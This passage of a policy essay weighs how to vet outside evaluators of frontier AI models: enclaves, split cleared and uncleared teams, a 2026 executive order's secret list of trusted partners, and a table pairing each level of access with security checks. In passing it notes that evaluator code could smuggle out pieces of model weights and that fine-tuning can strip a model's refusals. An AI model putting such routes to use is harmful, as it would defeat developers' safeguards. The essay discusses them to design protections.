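Beers and Toner think the foundational research problems are solved and only significant engineering work remains to scale up. That seems optimistic, since as of March 2026 the makers of suitable AI chips didn't promise protection against physical attacks. Whoever hosts the machine could therefore try to open it and steal the questions or the weights.

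If enclaves can work at that scale, they would protect the evaluator's questions as well as the weights, which a clearance can't do. The evaluators would never hold the weights, so all twelve could take part from their own office with little vetting. If the enclave returned only scores, the two Chinese nationals would never see answers that export law might control.

However, evaluators have to write each test in advance. In an earlier OpenMined project, the video site Dailymotion gave researchers mock data so they could develop their code before the company reviewed it and ran it on the real data. AI evaluators could practise on a small public model in the same way, but they would still need approval for each new test. The developer can also refuse any test it dislikes. Beers and Toner suggest that legislation could require companies to accept important research.

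The developer has a good reason to read the code, because a dishonest program could hide pieces of the weights in its results. OpenMined is working on ways to keep the evaluator's code private as well, which would remove this protection unless the enclave also capped the size of the output. Private questions create a similar problem for a developer that follows the SL5 draft, which requires it to screen incoming data for attacks on the model. The trial didn't address whether the model in the enclave is the one the developer will release, although OpenMined has proposed a check for that.

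### Uncleared designers and cleared testers

People who can't get a clearance could still design tests for others to run. In the example team, the five non-citizens could write the questions, choose the training data and debug the probes on a model with public weights. Cleared government testers would then run the tests on the developer's model in a secure room and send back the scores, and the non-citizens would revise the tests.

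The Federation of American Scientists has proposed something similar for testers. It wants the Pentagon to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors, and cleared officials to take the final decision. The centres already have secure buildings and technical staff. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money.

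Split teams would protect the weights well and let the designers come from any country. They would be worst at following up surprising results. A tester who received a probe by email may record an odd reading as noise when the researcher who built the probe might have recognised that it matters. Officials could also classify a result or not send it back. To reduce both problems, the two groups could agree beforehand that scores and error rates go back to the designers automatically, and at least one designer with a clearance could sit with the testers.

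The government may not have enough testers. The Institute for Law & AI describes the government's AI teams, including those at the national laboratories and its AI testing centre, as typically small and overextended. If they did all the white-box work, developers might wait longer for a tester than for a clearance.

### Approval by an unpublished list

The federal government's process for deciding who gets early access to models has been much less open. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which directs agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to anyone else, and work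 with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get it early. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

The government's reason for early access is defence. If a new model is good at finding software flaws, hospitals, banks and power companies would benefit from using it before attackers can. Some secrecy about the tests is also reasonable, since the details could help attackers.

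Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the unpublished framework for carrying out the order covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments, detailed logs record who uses them, and employees have limited access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes these to be the developer's own employees. These precautions resemble the secure rooms and access lists of a clearance regime.

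Partners are not chosen with the same rigour, at least in public. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 government-approved organisations (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). OpenAI said this shouldn't become the long-term default (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). The government allowed a broad launch about two weeks later. By early August roughly 100 organisations had early access to models, according to De Mooy, and the government had published no criteria for choosing them.

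The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* warns that officials could secretly give a new model to one party's national committee before an election and refuse it to the other's. This is hypothetical, but no published rule prevents it. The center, which leans left, also argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only, because developers saw the government bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's models in June. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, also calls the scheme a "de facto licensing regime" in Nolan's article. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), which draws on CNBC's reporting.

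A column in Semafor offers a more innocent explanation for the secrecy: the government doesn't yet have a developed testing method. That may explain why officials haven't published the tests, but they could still publish the criteria for trusted partners. De Mooy points out that export rules have long used public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods secret.

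In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked for the framework's release (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). It was still secret on 6 October, when Democrats pressed the White House again (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). By then, leading developers had signed a separate voluntary accord that includes independent audits (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). On 9 October, the Federation of American Scientists wrote that there were still no established criteria for trusted partners, and proposed that NIST publish some based on the function each partner performs.

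Trusted partners get early use of a product, mainly to defend their own systems, so joining the list of partners wouldn't give an evaluator access to weights. The list also wouldn't be a good model for approving evaluators, because an organisation missing from it can't tell whether it failed a test, offended an official or was never considered, while someone denied a clearance can read the guidelines, see a statement of reasons and ask for a hearing.

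### Checks for four kinds of access

The table below matches each kind of access to the least demanding checks that seem adequate. It is an illustration, and no government or developer has adopted it. A developer with weak computer security would have to fix that first.

| Access | Vetting | Room | Need-to-know rule | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, with safeguards on | Identity check and search of government lists | Evaluator's own office | The model under test and its documentation | Loss of access; civil suit |
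| Logged fine-tuning through an interface | Review of contacts and conduct | Own office, on a laptop the developer supplies | Any test that bears on the agreed risk, with no approval for each run | Civil suit; fixed-term ban across developers, with an appeal |
| Reading activations on site | The same review, plus an interview and a search of counterintelligence files | Locked room at the developer's office, without phones and with a cap on outgoing data | Everything relevant to the risk for two people; narrower lists for the rest | Prosecution under existing trade-secret and hacking laws |
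| Holding a copy of the weights | As for Top Secret, but accepting allied clearances; review of the organisation's funders | Room built like a SCIF, with no outside network | Two or three named people | New criminal offence of copying or transferring protected weights |

An evaluator who prompts a model with its safeguards on can do little more than a customer will be able to do after release. An identity check keeps out impostors, and a secure room would add almost nothing. The evaluator doesn't need the developer's internal files for this work. If she leaks one of the model's answers, the damage is usually small enough for a civil court to handle.

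Fine-tuning is riskier because it can remove the model's refusals. A helpful-only version already lacks them, so anyone who prompts one should meet the same conditions. The evaluator can work from an ordinary office because the weights stay on the developer's servers, but giving her a laptop for the work makes it harder for a hacker to use her login. Reviewers should look for undisclosed ties to a foreign government or unexplained income. The developer shouldn't approve each run, since the evaluator has to change the training data as results come in, and the logs would reveal requests unrelated to the test. A researcher with little money would care more about the ban than about damages, so she needs a way to contest the ban.

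Evaluators who read activations on site may learn the developer's technical ideas, which a cap on data can't protect. That risk justifies an interview and a search of government files, but not a full SCIF if the cap already prevents anyone from removing the weights. A developer at SL5 would probably use its Red Zone anyway. Two people need broad access to notice dangers that the developer has missed. Every evaluator should sign a notice listing the criminal laws that apply, as clearance holders do.

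Only a copy outside the developer's control calls for nearly the whole clearance regime. A single theft could not be undone, so the secure room and the short list of people with access matter as much as the vetting. Officials should also examine the organisation, including any funding from rival developers. The new offence would cover someone who posts private weights online for political reasons, which existing law does not.

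To apply the table to the example evaluator, suppose that the cannabis user quits using cannabis before signing her form and gets a clearance. The man with parents abroad doesn't get one, because his parents live in China and one works for a state-owned company. One of the two Chinese nationals has all her close family in California, and the other visits his parents in Chengdu every year. The three allied nationals could get clearances from their own governments.

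| Access | Staff who could work under the matched checks | Staff who could work if everyone needed a full US clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 12 | 6 |
| Fine-tuning | 12, two of them only on harmless biology | 6 |
| Reading activations | 10, one of them only on harmless biology | 6 |
| Holding a copy | 9 eligible, with two or three on the list | 6 |

In the fine-tuning row, export law keeps the two Chinese nationals away from the pathogen answers. The contacts review doesn't exclude the two men with parents in China, because someone who pressured them could get test results but not the weights. It does exclude both from on-site access, where they could reveal much more. The woman with family in California can still read activations, but her legal duty to the Chinese state prevents her from holding a copy of the weights. That leaves nine people who can hold a copy, the six cleared Americans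 and the three allied nationals.

The last row is based on optimistic assumptions about the organisation. The evaluator has no secure room or suitable computers and gets 40 percent of its money from abroad, so the copy would probably have to go to a host such as a national laboratory. The figure of six in the right-hand column also applies only if the evaluator has found a sponsor, and is otherwise zero.

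If each person has a 10 percent chance of finding a particular flaw, as assumed earlier, the ten who could read activations would together have a 65 percent chance of finding it, and the six with clearances would have a 47 percent chance. The gap depends partly on the assumptions about individuals. If the American's parents were retired teachers in Portugal, he would pass every check, so seven people would have clearances and eleven could read activations.
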